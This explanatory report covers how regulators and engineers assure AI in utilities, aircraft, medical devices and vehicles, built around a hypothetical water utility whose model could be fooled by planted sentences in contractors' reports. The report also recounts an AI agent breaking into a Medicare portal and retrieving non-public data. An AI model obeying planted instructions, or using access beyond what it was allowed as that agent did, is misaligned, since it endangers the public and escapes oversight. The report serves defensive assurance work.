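Regulators can't judge these systems without knowing where they are used. King's *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities already use AI for facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered 12 electricity, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations. Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026) reports that the regulators believe the growing use of AI creates new risks to critical infrastructure.

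Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* quotes the main requirements. In one filing, each utility must describe the AI system, its purpose and the level of human oversight for each use. In a second, it must disclose its rules for AI, including how it tests systems before deployment and how staff can override them. Both filings were due on 16 November unless the commission granted an extension. The commission will compare the rules with each utility's legal duty to provide safe and reliable service.

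The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the reports as twice-yearly, and the commission's chair also called them semiannual. But the order, which a member of the regulator's staff called "step zero", requires only two filings in total, according to Ampyx Cyber.

That description seems fair. The order doesn't approve or forbid anything, and the requirements that Ampyx Cyber quotes cover testing in general but don't require reporting how often attacks succeed. If the invented utility were in New York, it could truthfully report that a language model proposes pump settings and an engineer approves each one. The commission would then know which utility to ask, but not how often the engineer misses a dangerous proposal. Arizona's regulator opened a similar inquiry in March and scheduled a workshop for October.

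### Two executive orders

Federal action in 2026 concerned the equipment and defences around AI. An August executive order, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), restricts foreign-made equipment for power stations and high-voltage transmission. It covers industrial controllers, independent safety systems and transformers. The Secretary of Energy can block a purchase if certain foreign governments control the supplier or have jurisdiction over it, and the deal poses an undue risk of sabotage or another serious danger. The Secretary can also require a utility to isolate or remove equipment it already has, after considering the effect on reliability and safety.

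The order sets no approval rules for AI models. It covers software and digital services associated with the equipment, so it could probably apply to a foreign model built into a substation controller. It does not cover local distribution networks or water systems. The order is mainly about who supplied a product, so an American model that follows planted instructions raises no problem under it, while a more robust model from a listed country might. The Department of Energy was given 120 days, until 24 December, to publish any rules it needed.

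An earlier order, from June, directs the Department of Homeland Security to make AI security tools easier to obtain for operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that the order creates a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. These measures could help protect the computers around the utility's model, but the clearinghouse offers little help with a flaw in the model that nobody can fix.

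### Why the aircraft software standard doesn't fit

Aviation regulators approve software before it flies, usually using a standard called DO-178C. Developers break down what the system has to do into smaller requirements until a programmer can write code from them. They keep records that connect each requirement to the code and to a test, then measure how much of the code the tests run. At the strictest level, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Code that no test reaches is suspicious because it may perform a function that no requirement calls for.

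Most of this doesn't work for a neural network. Its code is short and repetitive, mainly multiplying and adding numbers, and nearly the same lines run for every input. A single photograph of an empty sky might run all of them, giving the developer complete coverage without showing whether the network can detect an approaching glider. The network's behaviour comes from its weights. A developer can require it to detect aircraft two kilometres away, but can't break that requirement into smaller ones that explain why a particular weight should be 0.31.

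The method also can't expose hidden functions in a neural network. Planting a secret command in ordinary software requires extra code, which reviewers may find, but poisoning training data changes only the network's weights. DO-178C still suits the program that runs the network, but complying with it doesn't show that the network has learned the right thing.

Learned models are attractive in aviation for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as recognising objects in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). However, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

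### The replacement standard

EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through a committee formed in 2019. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. A companion report on use cases has been delayed by about a year, to June 2027.

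EUROCAE also lists a separate report on information security for AI in aviation, due on the same day as the machine-learning standard. Giving specialists their own document makes sense, but a developer could then meet the machine-learning standard and leave protection against attacks to another team. Even after the standard is published, manufacturers can't rely on it for approval until regulators accept it.

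### What European regulators plan to ask

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in describing the evidence it wants. For a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) summarised its four levels of AI:

- At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or influencing decisions.
- At level 1, it assists a person who decides.
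- At level 2, it takes decisions or actions itself under human oversight.
- At level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention.

The water utility's model would be at level 1, and would move to level 2 if it could change pump speeds by itself while an engineer watched.

An applicant should define what the system is for, where it may operate and what it must not do. It should explain how it chose, labelled and protected the training data, and provide test results for normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. It should also show that the human role is realistic. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, which fits the experiments with radiologists who followed bad advice. The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. An AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output.

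That last rule is sensible if regulators interpret "independently" strictly. At the utility, a second calculation from the original report and live pressure readings would be much closer to an independent check than a review by an engineer who relies on the model's summary.

Attacks are one concern among many in this framework. EASA asks how the applicant protects its data and how it will detect cyber threats after deployment. Its 2024 guidance also includes information-security objectives that vary with risk, but it sets no limit for attacks comparable to the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures.

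Most of this is not yet law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to bring aviation into line with the EU AI Act. It planned a second proposal in 2026 that would apply them to each area of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance on level 3 systems, including those that operate with no person present, and took comments until 12 August.

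Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach their decisions. Applied strictly, this would exclude most neural networks. EASA instead asks for as much explanation as the use requires, so it could approve a network that nobody fully understands if the other evidence were strong enough.

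### An aircraft detector under review

PilotEye is the best-documented test of whether regulators will approve such a network. Cameras on a small aircraft feed images to a neural network, which warns the pilot about other aircraft nearby. The Swiss company Daedalean developed PilotEye with Avidyne, an American maker of cockpit electronics. Avidyne applied for approval in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*.

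By June 2025, the FAA and EASA had completed two of four planned audits, and approval was expected by the end of that year (AIN, *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots*, 2025). In October 2025, AOPA, an American pilots' association, wrote that no safety-critical AI technology had yet been certified for civil aviation. By then, the review had lasted almost four years.

The makers had chosen a relatively easy case. They sought approval at level C, the software level for failures with no worse than a "major" effect. The pilot still flies the aircraft and looks out of the window. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told the journalist Alex Scerri that the company locks the model before installing it, so it can't learn or change in flight. The system also uses the radio signals that many aircraft send to report their positions.

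Locking the model keeps the test results valid, because the aircraft carries the exact version that regulators examined, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool. A paint pattern that hides a drone from the model should work against every aircraft with the same version. Radio signals from a drone offer some protection because paint doesn't affect them, but a hostile drone doesn't have to transmit any.

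European certification rules for large aircraft already require protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions". This wording may not cover attacks that use paint to mislead an AI model, because it is hard to call paint electronic.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised far more machine-learning models than aviation regulators have. Before devices go on sale, it reviews most of those that could seriously harm a patient. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has also given it specific powers over the cybersecurity of devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

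The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. The law requires regular updates for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. The word "unacceptable" implies that a manufacturer may leave some known vulnerabilities in place. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act bans known exploitable vulnerabilities, so it is harder to reconcile with a permanent flaw.

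In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for a threat model, diagrams of the device's connections, and results from security tests, including attempts to break in. Because the FDA considers it impossible to derive the probability of a cyberattack from past data, manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness. If an attack could hurt a patient, they must also include it in the safety assessment.

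The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI lists data poisoning and model evasion, its term for deceiving a model with crafted inputs, among the threats a manufacturer should consider. For a model that detects tumours in X-rays, the manufacturer might explain where its training images came from and show that the software rejects any image without the scanner's digital signature. This check would keep images altered by an intruder on the hospital network from reaching the model, but it wouldn't make the model itself more robust. The FDA sets no maximum attack success rate, so its reviewers have to judge whether such measures are enough.

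In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. The evidence for this early authorisation included a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, in which IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild eye disease and 89.5% of those without it. The FDA limited its use to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and the manufacturer specified which camera to use.

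Those figures are for photographs that nobody had tampered with. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues reported in *Science* that tiny changes to the image could make experimental models for the same disease give wrong results. An attacker would still need access to the image between the camera and the software, which the newer security rules are meant to prevent. The FDA generally doesn't publish the applications it rejects, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever refused a model for being too easy to attack.

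### Road vehicles

Most of Europe and many other countries require type approval, in which a national authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell vehicles built to it. UN Regulation 155 sets the cybersecurity requirements for this approval. The authority first audits how the manufacturer manages security across the company and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It then examines the risk assessment, protective measures and tests for each vehicle type. The manufacturer must continue to monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

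The European Union has applied the regulation to all new vehicles since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol versions of its Macan and 718 there because their older electronics didn't comply. Their withdrawal didn't involve AI, but it shows that a security rule can take a popular car off the market.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in vehicles. This voluntary specification extends two older standards, one on faults in electronics and one on systems that are unsafe on the road even when they work as designed. A manufacturer that follows it derives safety requirements for the AI component from the needs of the whole vehicle, decides what data the component needs, tests it, and builds an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity engineering.

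The UN's rules on automated driving connect safety and cybersecurity more directly. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. The manufacturer must show that the system won't cause a collision that a competent and careful driver could have foreseen and prevented. It must also show, by complying with Regulation 155, that cyberattacks won't impair the system. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving that relies on a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring on the road.

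Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in December 2021. At first the system could drive only on motorways, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and the driver had to take over on request. It combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so an altered camera image would conflict with the readings from two other kinds of sensor.

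A gap remains between the two regulations. Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", but a sticker on a stop sign doesn't touch any component of the car. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco also stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Engineers can disagree about whether that was a cyberattack or an unusual road condition.

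In the United States, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards instead of seeking type approval, and some states issue permits for driverless cars. California suspended the permits of the operator Cruise in October 2023 after one of its cars hit a pedestrian, whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her along the road. The state found the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. No attacker was involved, but the case shows how much a permit system depends on what the company tells the regulator.

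### How closely safety and security approval are joined

| Sector | Who decides | How security enters the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial control in the US | Usually the operator | The agencies' advice covers both, but nobody has to follow it |
| Aircraft | FAA, EASA and other national authorities | Through separate security requirements; the AI standard and its security report are both drafts |
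| Medical devices in the US | The FDA | In the same application; attacks that could hurt patients enter the safety assessment |
| Road vehicles under UN rules | A national approval authority | Through a separate approval that the automated-driving rule requires |

Medical device rules connect safety and security most closely. The same agency reviews the evidence for both, and a manufacturer can't treat an attack that might injure someone as only an IT problem. The vehicle rules also require both, but a manufacturer can divide the work between two teams, and neither may take responsibility for an attack that uses an altered road sign. Aviation has the strictest safety evidence and long experience with both safety and security, but its approach to attacks on learned models is the least settled of these three. The industrial guidance combines safety and security quite well on paper, but it helps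 only if operators follow it.

The utility could copy the medical approach without waiting for a regulator. Its security team would tell the safety engineers that the planted sentence could cause low pressure at the hospital, and would describe how easy the attack is instead of guessing how often it will happen. The engineers would then have to show what keeps the dialysis machines supplied with water when the attack succeeds.

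## The assurance case and keeping an approval valid

The engineers could set out that demonstration in an assurance case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced an earlier form, the safety case, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Unlike a certificate, which shows that a system met a standard, an assurance case lets readers follow the reasoning and look for the weak step.

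### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the large one. Engineers often draw the result as a tree, using a standard set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. They also write down the circumstances they assume. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the argument holds only while those circumstances do.

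A good case also records the doubts about it, which specialists call defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test in which the water utility's limiter allowed a forbidden speed. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop trusting the support for a claim. For example, if the testers used an old map of the water mains, the limits may still be safe, but the test no longer shows that they are.

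### A method for machine learning

The best-known method of building an assurance case for a learned model is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each with a template for its part of the argument.

| Stage | What it produces | What the utility could supply |
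|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the model, given the rest of the system | Very few, if the limiter works |
| Requirements | Measurable targets for the model | A maximum error rate on honest reports |
| Data | Data sets, with reasons to think they are suitable | Old contractors' reports, but little about what the underlying model learned from |
| Learning | The model and a record of how the developer trained it | Records of the final tuning only |
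| Verification | Results on inputs the model has not seen | Tests on recent reports; the red team's results |
| Deployment | Tests of the whole system, a log of expected errors and a plan for monitoring | Tests of the limiter; results from planted dangerous proposals |

The process yields 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an assurance case built with this process for a system that brakes for pedestrians.

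AMLAS fits a language model less well. Paterson and colleagues note that they are mainly concerned with older types of model, such as image classifiers. AMLAS also doesn't directly suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) had to adapt it for that purpose in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Developers typically use reinforcement learning as one step in training a language model, so the utility would have limited evidence for the two middle stages, data and learning.

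The utility can avoid this problem at the scoping stage. Hawkins and colleagues allow engineers to require less of the model if a component that doesn't learn backs it up, so the utility can rely mostly on the limiter.

AMLAS also contains little about attackers. It mentions them at the deployment stage as one source of faulty inputs. Other work gives security its own assurance case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, a 2025 thesis, is meant to help manufacturers show that their products are acceptably secure. If the safety and security cases are separate, neither could end up covering the planted sentence. Robin Bloomfield and colleagues argued for combining the two in a 2013 paper subtitled "If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe".

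### The utility's case written out

The utility's top claim is that no contractor's report can cause a dangerous pump setting, meaning one that could burst a main or drop the hospital's pressure below what the dialysis machines need. The utility assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes. A report can then do harm only if a dangerous proposal gets past the limiter, so the utility has four smaller claims to support.

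| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every proposal goes through the limiter before it reaches a pump | A network diagram; an attempted break-in by testers | An engineer can type the model's number into a control screen that bypasses the limiter |
| The limiter rejects every setting outside its limits | A mathematical proof about the code; a million forbidden test proposals | One accepted test proposal; a mix-up between units of pressure |
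| No setting inside the limits is dangerous, alone or together with those at other stations | Simulations of the pipes at every hour and level of demand; trials on the real pumps | A harmful combination inside the limits; an outdated map of the mains |
| The limits and the sensor readings they depend on stay correct | Records of who changed the limits; sensor checks | One password that can both approve proposals and edit limits; a faulty sensor |

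None of these claims depends on how the model behaves. The red team's results and the tests of the duty engineer belong in another branch of the case, about how often a dangerous proposal reaches the limiter or gets past a person. That branch is useful if the limiter branch contains a mistake, but it can't support a claim that *no* report can do harm, because a model that resists 99 attacks in 100 only makes harm rarer. The limiter branch also covers a contractor who lies about a bearing, because the limiter receives the same numbers either way.

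Unfortunately, the third claim is false, because the limits have to allow full speed for fires, even at three in the morning.

One fix is to set narrower limits for the model's proposals than for the pumps. During a fire, the engineer would set the pumps to full speed by hand. The model would then be no help in the most unusual conditions, when the engineer may most want it. If the simulations still found harmful combinations, the utility would have to narrow the limits again or make a weaker claim. And since the limiter can fail (the invented figure was 1 miss in 1,000), the utility would need to qualify the word "no" in its claim with a failure rate.

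### Why a convincing case can be wrong

In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the fire hazard. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Assurance cases are prone to this bias because the author's job is to argue that the system is safe.

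*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that people writing an assurance case search systematically for defeaters and record them in the case. It also describes the countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. If the utility asked an engineer to write a countercase arguing that a report *can* cause a dangerous setting, the engineer would probably find the full-speed problem within a morning.

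The evidence for these remedies is encouraging but limited. In interviews with 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), participants generally found defeaters valuable, but said that it is hard to know when to stop looking for them and that a case full of resolved doubts may look stronger than it is. *CoDefeater* reports that language models suggested both known and new defeaters for two example systems. Neither study tested whether the resulting cases led to safer systems. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that case authors justify every doubt they include or dismiss, so that reviewers can spot those included only for show.

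*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how reviewers may have to search through documents to find the argument, which can lead them to check mainly the presentation. Authors also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's case, was too lax and compliant.

The utility could choose and pay its own reviewer instead of accepting the developer's. It could also hire the reviewer early, since *Assurance 2.0* notes that outside reviewers usually arrive near the end. But a reviewer who relies on the developer for all the evidence isn't very independent, whoever pays. This is another reason to base the case on the limiter, which any competent reviewer can test, rather than on the underlying model, whose training data only its developer can inspect. The utility could also plant a few errors in the case to see whether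 the reviewer finds them.

A more basic objection is that nobody can say how confident an assurance case should make us. Suppose the author is 95% sure of each of the utility's four claims. If the doubts are independent, the author should be 0.95⁴, or about 81%, sure that all four are true. But if the author splits each claim in two and is 95% sure of each half, the figure falls to 66%, even though the pumps haven't changed. The author could likewise raise the figure by merging claims.

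Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed published methods for such calculations in 2017 and showed that the methods can give implausible results. They also objected that the inventors usually offered a worked example instead of a controlled experiment. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an "illusion of rigor", and the interviewed practitioners preferred qualitative methods.

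A case can still include numbers for things the utility can count, such as how many planted proposals its engineers miss and how often the limiter's hardware fails. For the case as a whole, a list of unresolved doubts would be more useful than a percentage, because a hospital manager could read the list and object.

### What makes an approval expire

Even a sound assurance case describes one system in one set of circumstances. When ordinary software changes, engineers can work out which parts are affected and recheck only those. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why this doesn't work for a learned model. Even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result, so any change to the data or the training process probably means validating the whole model again. Changes elsewhere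 in the plant can also make the old test data unsuitable. Adelard advises operators to consider, before they build the system, whether they can keep revalidating it, and suggests that this may be feasible only where they expect few changes.

The utility's two branches age at different speeds.

| What happens | Effect on the limiter branch | Effect on the branch about the model and the engineer |
|---|---|---|
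| The supplier updates the model | None | Repeat all the tests |
| Somebody publishes a new attack on the model | None, unless it also affects the limiter | Repeat the red-team test with the new attack |
| The utility lets the model propose valve positions too | Extend the limits and simulate the pipes again | Repeat all the tests |
| Contractors start writing reports with AI | None | Test on recent reports |
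| A new housing estate raises demand | Simulate the pipes again | Check whether the proposals still make sense |

The last two rows are examples of drift, a gradual change that makes the original test data less representative. Drift and new attacks are easy to miss because nobody at the utility has changed anything. Somebody therefore needs to be responsible for reading about new attacks, and the approval should have an end date in case that person misses one.

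An assurance case based on the limiter remains valid through most changes to the model, which matters when suppliers release new versions every few months. Changes to the pipes invalidate it, but water companies already keep records of those, so the utility would be relying on a practice it already knows.

### Changes approved in advance

Repeating the whole approval for every update would discourage developers from improving their models. To avoid this for medical devices, Congress authorized the FDA in December 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

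For example, the maker of a model that detects tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan could allow the update only if the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one, with no more false alarms, on a set of images that the developers have never used for training.

Such plans suit changes the manufacturer can foresee. The manufacturer can promise to test each version against a fixed set of attacks, but that set won't include attacks discovered later. The FDA also generally doesn't require a new application for a change that only strengthens a device's cybersecurity. A manufacturer could seldom use that exemption for a retrained model, because training it to resist attacks may also change how it reads ordinary images.

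The utility has no regulator to approve a plan, but it could agree on a plan with its supplier. Under that plan, a new version might go into service only after it had processed last year's reports with no more errors than the old version, and after the red team had repeated its attacks.

### When the supplier changes the model without asking

The plan works only if the utility knows about a change in advance. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can replace it with no visible change to the utility's own equipment.

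Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes this problem in the electricity industry. The reliability standard CIP-010 requires operators of the high-voltage grid to record the configuration of important systems and control changes to it. A supplier's update can alter the recommendation on an operator's screen without changing that record, so the update never enters the utility's approval process. The same can happen when a supplier switches on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or when an employee connects an approved tool to a new source of data. CIP-010 doesn't apply to water companies, so the invented utility would have to write its own rule.

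The utility's contract could require the supplier to keep the model at a fixed version and give, say, 60 days' notice of any change. This only delays the problem, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. The utility should also check for changes itself. Every morning, with the connection to the pumps blocked, software could send the model the same 50 old reports, including some hostile ones, and compare its proposals with the previous day's. A language model's answers vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the utility would have to learn how much variation is normal. The check could also miss an update that affected only an unusual kind of report.

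### Monitoring and disclosure

Hawkins and colleagues require operators to monitor both the model's output and the assumptions behind the assurance case. In one example, the developers of a pedestrian detector assumed daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest checking statistically whether new inputs resemble the training data. This check can reveal a change in how contractors write, but it could easily miss a planted sentence.

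The limiter's rejections would be a better warning. One forbidden proposal may come from a misread number, but the utility should phone the contractor if three come from the same contractor's login in a week. It should keep the original report, the model's answer and the version number for every proposal, or nobody will be able to work out what happened.

If the utility finds a sentence that reliably fools the model, it should tell the supplier privately, because attackers could use the sentence if it were published. With ordinary software, researchers often give the maker about 90 days to issue a patch before they publish. There may be no patch for a sentence like this, but if the supplier warns other utilities, they could use the time to tighten their limits.

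### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Several laws set deadlines for reporting, though few of their authors had language models in mind.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | Early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw; fuller notice within 72 hours | Since 11 September 2026 |
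| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators of essential services, including many water suppliers | Early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours; fuller notice within 72 hours; final report a month later | Yes, through national laws |
| FDA device reporting rules | Makers of medical devices | 30 days for a death or serious injury; five working days if urgent action is needed | Yes |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators of critical infrastructure | 12 hours for an incident with a significant impact; 72 hours for a lesser one | Yes |
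| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators in 16 sectors | 72 hours for an incident; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Not as of late September 2026 |

Congress passed the American law in 2022, but its deadlines don't apply until CISA publishes the final rules. Poireault (2026), in *US*, reports that CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target in May 2026, and that the government then aimed for September. The 2024 draft rules would cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, including one that serves a town of 50,000.

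Most of these duties apply only after something has gone wrong. If a planted sentence leads the model to propose an action and the limiter blocks it, the utility probably doesn't have to tell anyone, even though another utility with looser limits would badly want to know.

### The Medicare portal

In an Australian case from 2026, the news reached the government late. The case involved an AI agent breaking into ordinary software rather than an attack on a model, but the government depended on the developer to discover the breach and report it, as the utility would. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament.

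- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had documented the incident during a review of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public.
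- **11 September:** The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirmed that the flaw was real.

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

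Because of the delay, the portal's owner didn't know for 83 days that the server would carry out a stranger's instructions without a password. Anyone else who found the flaw meanwhile could have used it, and the agency had no particular reason to look for it. The late notice also did political damage out of proportion to the breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet investigated, and its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. The government now plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents rapidly.

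A 24-hour deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have solved only part of the problem. It would have removed most of the last 29 of the 83 days, but not the roughly 54 that passed before OpenAI had documented the breach. To shorten that first period, developers have to monitor their agents during each run instead of reviewing the records weeks later. The government's procedures also need work. They were designed for malicious attacks, and PM&C found that they weren't suited to recognising an incident of this kind.

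If the supplier of the utility's model found an attack sentence that worked on every copy, the same delays could leave all the supplier's customers exposed for a summer. The utility should therefore give the supplier a phone number that someone answers at night.

### Going back to manual operation

Whoever answers the phone needs the authority to switch the model off. If a manager worried about the electricity bill has to approve the decision, the model will probably stay on until morning. The assurance case should list an unexplained change in the morning test and a warning from the supplier among the reasons for switching the model off at once. The engineer must also be able to disconnect it without the supplier's help. Adelard warns that intervention has to come early enough to reach a safe state, and that handing control to a person can be especially difficult. The utility should time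 the switch in a drill and compare that time with how long a bad setting takes to lower the hospital's pressure.

The utility can easily return to the fixed pump schedule, but the contractors' reports will keep arriving and someone has to read them, because one may describe a main that really does need lower pressure until Thursday. If the utility let its clerk go when it bought the model, it may have nobody left who knows how to handle the reports.

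## Who pays when a known flaw causes harm

Suppose the utility doesn't switch the model off in time. Someone uses a contractor's stolen password to file a report containing a planted sentence. The model proposes slowing two pumping stations at once, and the duty engineer approves. Pressure at the hospital drops, the standby pump fails to start, and a dialysis patient is seriously injured. The engineer quickly returns the pumps to full speed and a main bursts, flooding a family's basement and ruining a bakery's ovens.

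The attacker is liable for all of the harm, but the police may never identify them, and an attacker is unlikely to have insurance. The contractor may be liable for protecting the password poorly, but a two-person inspection firm can't pay for a lifetime of medical care. The victims will therefore seek compensation from the utility and its two suppliers, the developer that trained the language model and the integrator that built it into the software that proposes pump settings. All three organisations knew that a planted sentence might fool the model.

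### Europe's new rules for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were careful. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs those placed on the market earlier.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now counts software as a product, and according to its preamble this applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. The integrator therefore can't avoid the directive by renting out its system through a web page, although doing so might take the system outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

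The integrator is the manufacturer of the whole system, and the model developer is the manufacturer of a component. The developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the system defective, and the patient could then claim the full amount from either company. But the developer has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the whole system. It would argue that the integrator should have limited what the model's proposals could do, much as NVIDIA blames the application for letting hostile text through.

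The utility is usually only a customer. It becomes a manufacturer if it writes the software for its own use, or if it substantially changes the system, such as by removing the limiter, and puts it back into service. The utility also manufactures water, which the directive treats as a product. If low pressure let dirty water seep into a cracked main, anyone who fell ill could sue the utility over the water. People whose supply was cut off would find it harder to argue that the water was defective.

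The directive compensates people, not businesses, and only for some losses.

| Loss | Can the victim claim it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The patient's injuries, treatment and lost income | Yes |
| The patient's pain and suffering | If national law allows it |
| The family's flooded basement | Yes |
| The bakery's ovens | No, because the bakery uses them only for business |
| The bakery's lost sales | No |
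| The utility's burst main | No |

National parliaments have to turn the directive into law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so and 12 other countries as having drafts. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Austria ended its public consultation only on 12 November and that its government had not yet sent parliament a bill.

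### Is a model with a known flaw defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, whether or not the manufacturer knew of the flaw. The integrator's best argument is that a system with a well-documented flaw may still be safe enough because of its other safeguards. That argument is weak in this case because the system let two stations slow down together, which a joint limit could have prevented with a few lines of code.

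The integrator can't use a warning to its customer as a defense. According to the preamble, a warning doesn't make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A warning that "this product may be susceptible to prompt injection" might satisfy a security standard, but it won't defeat the patient's claim.

The patient can't win just by showing that a better model exists, because a newer and safer product doesn't by itself make an older one defective. But a manufacturer that can still update its software remains responsible if the product is unsafe because it lacks an update. No update will eliminate prompt injection, but a court could decide that an update imposing a tighter limit was necessary.

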